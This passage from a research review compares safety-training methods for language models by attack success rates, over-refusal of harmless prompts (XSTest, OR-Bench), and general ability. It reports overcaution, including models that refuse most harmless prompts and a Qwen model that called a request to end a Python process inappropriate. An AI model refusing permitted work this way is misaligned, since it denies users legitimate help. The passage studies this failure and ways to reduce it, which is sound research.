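Akhondzadeh and colleagues also retested the models that Hu and colleagues had trained on varied requests. At least one attack worked on 44% of harmful requests for Qwen and 47% for Llama. Qwen answered 50.0% of the XSTest prompts, and Llama answered 42.4%. Self-distillation therefore made both models more robust, but it reduced Qwen's helpfulness much more than Llama's. Llama may have lost less because half of its ordinary training requests were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, though other settings differed too. The 44% for Qwen is far above the 18% that Hu and colleagues measured, mainly because one attack was more effective in the retest,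 so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

The clearest evidence on the preserving term comes from training Llama for one round with and without it:

| Training | Attacked successfully | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the preserving term | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| Without it | 1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Without the term, the model answered none of the 250 harmless prompts, yet its MMLU score hardly changed. Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities of the listed options, so the model has no chance to refuse. Stable scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that a model is still helpful.

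After five rounds, Qwen refused 68% of XSTest prompts in which a word has a second, dangerous meaning, up from 8%. Some of these refusals still contained the answer. When asked how to end a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to how a training step on one prompt changes the model's responses to others. For a small step on prompt $x$, the change in the response to another prompt $x'$ is roughly proportional to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which measures how far the two prompts' outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, and that ordinary safety training did not reduce it. As they trained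 a small Qwen model to refuse harmful prompts, it also refused more of the harmless ones.

Their remedy adds a stage before safety training. A contrastive loss pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless look-alikes, and ordinary safety training follows. Each cell gives the result of safety training alone, then the result with the extra stage:

| Model | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU |
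|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 59% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 71% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 61% → 59% |

The models became much more helpful with little or no loss of safety, so much of the over-refusal was avoidable. But accuracy on a set of science questions fell by three to six points, and a language model rated the two larger models' answers slightly lower than those from the same models without the extra stage. Lu and colleagues tested safety on a fixed set of 938 prompts, so their results do not show whether the benefit would hold against an attacker who adapts to the model.

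### Training on corrected reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a small misstep in this reasoning often grows until the model gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and then recovers. In 800 of these, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request but ends in a refusal. In the other 200, it starts towards refusing a harmless request but ends in a helpful answer.

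The table compares versions of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model. The last column shows how often disguised harmful requests from a public test set succeeded.

| Training | XSTest prompts refused | Other harmless prompts refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.8% | 10.4% | 26.0% |
| STAR-1 | 42.0% | 33.3% | 17.3% |
| SafeChain | 28.8% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| UnsafeChain | 24.8% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
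| RealSafe-R1 (15,000 examples) | 66.4% | 60.6% | 4.8% |
| AdvChain | 18.0% | 12.7% | 9.0% |

AdvChain refused only slightly more harmless prompts than the original model, and fewer than any of the conventionally trained versions. Only RealSafe-R1 resisted the attacks better than AdvChain, but it refused most harmless prompts.

General ability changed little. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on the mathematics test MATH-500. It fell from 37.6% to 36.5% on a programming test and from 51.3% to 49.3% on the AIME 2024 competition, where two points is less than one of the 30 problems.

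AdvChain's advantage may come partly from including harmless requests in training, whether or not the reasoning contains a corrected mistake. Zhu and colleagues did not test this by training on the same 200 requests with ordinary helpful answers. When Lu and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to ordinary safety training, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% on one model but did not improve on the other two. The proportions of AdvChain's two kinds of example also act much like the weight $\lambda$. With the total fixed at 1,000, more examples of rejecting harmful requests made the model safer, and more examples of overcoming hesitation made it more helpful.

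### Why comparing different models gives a different answer

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones ($r = -0.032$). They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

This correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 21 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Leaving it out changes the correlation to about −0.40. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation, but chance could still explain one of this size. The two language models that graded the responses agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance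 (0.36), which suggests that unsafe answers are hard to measure. Such noise tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They tested different models than Al Hasan and Biswas did, and they counted only refusals as safe, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe.

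Neither correlation can show what training does to one model, because the models also differ in size, data and general quality. Take two invented models, each with a lightly and a heavily safety-trained version:

| Model and safety training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A, light | 2% | 10% |
| A, heavy | 10% | 2% |
| B, light | 12% | 20% |
| B, heavy | 20% | 12% |

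Heavier training affects both models equally, making them comply with fewer adversarial requests but refuse more harmless ones. But if each developer releases only one version, model B looks worse than model A on both measures, whichever versions they choose. Comparing the released models would suggest that the two failures increase together, although heavier training reduces the first and increases the second.

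The right experiment would be to train several copies of a single model, varying only the weight $\lambda$, with a few random starts for each value, and then test every copy on the same harmless requests and against the same attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues came close with their two versions of Llama, but they compared only two weights and trained each version once. Hu and colleagues tried a range of weights but also varied the number of attack steps, so their curve does not isolate the effect of the weight.
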